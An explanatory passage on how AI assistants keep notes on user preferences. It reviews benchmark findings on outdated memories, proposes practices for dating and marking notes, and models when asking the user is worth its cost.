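An assistant can have a correct note and still answer badly. When Li and colleagues told the assistant exactly what the user wanted, it nearly always selected the right setting. But its replies then matched the setting well only 60% of the time for the five hardest settings, which included terse answers, compared with 95% for the others. Models tend to write too much, so our user might still get long answers even when the note correctly records that she wants short ones.

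### Notes that outlive the preference

Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, measured how much outdated notes lower the quality of answers. Their test, Memora, simulates ten users over a week, a month and three months, during which they add, change and withdraw information. An answer earns credit for current information and loses some for outdated information:

$$\text{score} = \max\big(0,\; P - \lambda(1 - F)\big)$$

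Here *P* is the share of required current information that the answer includes, *F* is the share of outdated information that it leaves out, and λ is the share of checks that concern outdated information.

The penalty reduced the credit of six memory systems by about 12% on the one-week histories and 29% on the three-month ones, so the systems relied more on outdated notes as their stores grew. The researchers examined 25 wrong recommendations from the best system for that task and attributed 16 to outdated memory. In one, the user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the system recommended a historical biography. All six systems wrote their answers with GPT-4o-mini, an old model, so stronger models might do better with the same notes.

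*PersonaMem-v3* found that notes can also help. On questions asked after a preference had changed or expired, GPT-5.5 scored 79.7% with a regularly updated text summary, the highest of all eight set-ups, 73.1% with the full history, and 56.9% with a search-based memory, the lowest. Relying on an outdated preference counts as a serious failure wherever the test checks for it. But answers can also lose points for other faults, so the missing 20 to 43 points don't directly measure how often the models used outdated preferences.

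The results probably differ from those on HorizonBench because PersonaMem-v3 bases its users on records of repeated behaviour, which a summary can capture. A summary can easily leave out a single remark about a life event, which is the kind of evidence HorizonBench uses.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a later remark undermines an earlier one without contradicting it. For example, if a user who cycles to work every day mentions months later that she has broken her leg, the assistant should stop suggesting cycling routes. The 400 scenarios include direct updates, where both remarks concern the same fact, and knock-on effects like this one. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the nine language models tested, at 55.2% overall.

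| What Gemini 3.1 Pro had to do | Direct update | Knock-on effect |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether the old information still holds | 92% | 69% |
| Take the change into account in an ordinary request | 71% | 55% |
| Correct a request that assumes the old information | 30% | 14% |

The last row matters less for preferences than for facts. If our user asks for "the usual short version", the request is good evidence that she still wants one, and the system should provide it. Without that row, Gemini's average would be 72%.

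Chao and colleagues also examined how one memory system, LightMem, handled new information. In 60.5% of cases, the three stored entries it looked up for comparison included the outdated one. It classified only 3.3% of these outdated entries as needing an update, so old notes remained alongside new ones.

### What to record with each note

These failures suggest how a system should keep its notes:

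1. Date each note, and update the date when new evidence supports it.
2. Record the situation as well as the preference. A note about "short answers to spreadsheet questions" is less likely to affect contracts than one about "short answers".
3. Keep the evidence, in the user's own words where possible, so that the system can check a rewritten note against it.
4. Mark a note as tentative after one mention, unless she has stated a lasting wish, such as "always keep these short".
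5. When she mentions a life event, look for every note that it could affect, including notes on other subjects. Mark these as doubtful, but don't replace them yet.
6. When a preference has clearly changed, move the old note to an archive. *PACMI* points out that it may still be useful as a record of the past.

For our user, one note might develop like this (an invented example):

| | After one request | Three months later | After she changes teams |
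|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Short answers to spreadsheet questions | The same | The same |
| Evidence | Asked once for a shorter answer | Asked on three separate days | The same, all from before the move |
| Last supported | 3 March | 10 June | 10 June |
| Status | Tentative | Settled | Doubtful |

To decide when a preference is lasting, *PersonaMem-v3* gives one point for a deliberate action, such as a like, and half a point for an indirect sign. It requires 20 points if the evidence is deliberate and 50 if it is indirect. Those thresholds suit social media, where each user produced over 4,000 events in a month, but a chatbot user might never reach them. With a 20% flip rate, each consistent sign multiplies the odds by four, so three independent signs turn even odds into 64 to 1. Three remarks made in one hurried afternoon aren't independent, so it is worth recording the date of each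 remark.

Some evidence supports the fifth step. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that searches for affected notes whenever new information arrives, then keeps each one, archives it, replaces it or marks the matter as unknown. With GPT-4o-mini, this raised the overall score on their test from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from recognising outdated information and refusing to rely on it. The prototype was evidently worse at giving good answers without that information. On ordinary requests it scored only 32% for direct updates and 43% for knock-on effects, less than Gemini 3.1 Pro did by reading the conversations.

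### When a question is worth asking

A doubtful note leaves the system with three choices: keep following it, switch to the opposite, or ask. The cost of a wrong assumption depends on how long the error would last. Suppose the system would otherwise take a month to notice a change, during which our user asks 50 work questions, and each answer of the wrong length loses her 0.2, as before. Suppose also that her reply to a direct question is right nine times in ten. If *p* is the probability that her preference has changed, the expected losses are

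$$\text{keep: } 10p, \qquad \text{switch: } 10(1-p), \qquad \text{ask and follow her reply: } 1 + c$$

where 10 is 50 × 0.2, the 1 allows for wrong replies, and *c* is the cost of the question itself.

HorizonBench's survey of real people gives a rough starting point for *p*. In the 17.5% of events that counted as changing preferences, an average of 2.6 of the six related preferences changed. An event therefore has about an 8% chance of changing any one related preference (0.175 × 2.6/6), not counting events that changed only one preference or all six. The other two probabilities in the table and the losses are made up.

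| | An ordinary event | A new job | A new job, and she asks for more detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the preference has changed | 8% | 25% | 60% |
| Keep the note | 0.8 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Switch to long answers | 9.2 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Ask | 1.0 + *c* | 1.0 + *c* | 1.0 + *c* |

After an ordinary event, the system should keep the note and not ask. The chance that she now wants long answers is only 8%, and even if she said she did, short ones would remain slightly more likely to suit her, so asking would not change the system's choice. A new job, however, directly affects how she works. Asking then reduces her loss by 1.5, before subtracting the burden of the question, which is as much as she would lose from seven or eight answers of the wrong length.

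If each of those answers would waste 20 seconds of her time, asking is worthwhile as long as it takes her less than two and a half minutes. A one-line question below a finished reply takes perhaps ten seconds. A question that interrupts her work and breaks her concentration for ten minutes would do more harm than the outdated note. Asking is also less useful if she uses the system less. If she asked only five work questions a month, it would save her about 15 seconds, and even the one-line question would hardly be worthwhile.

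The system uses the marks on its notes to decide when to consider asking the user. Without them, a system may stop asking once it has a note on everything, as Liang and colleagues' household assistant did.

The system could give the user the short answer and ask whether she would like the reasoning as well. It shouldn't open the question with her new job, because *PersonaMem-v3* counts it as a failure if an assistant announces what it knows about someone. If she says yes, the system should add the reasoning and record the date and the type of question. If she ignores the offer, the system should keep treating the note as doubtful, because she may have been busy.
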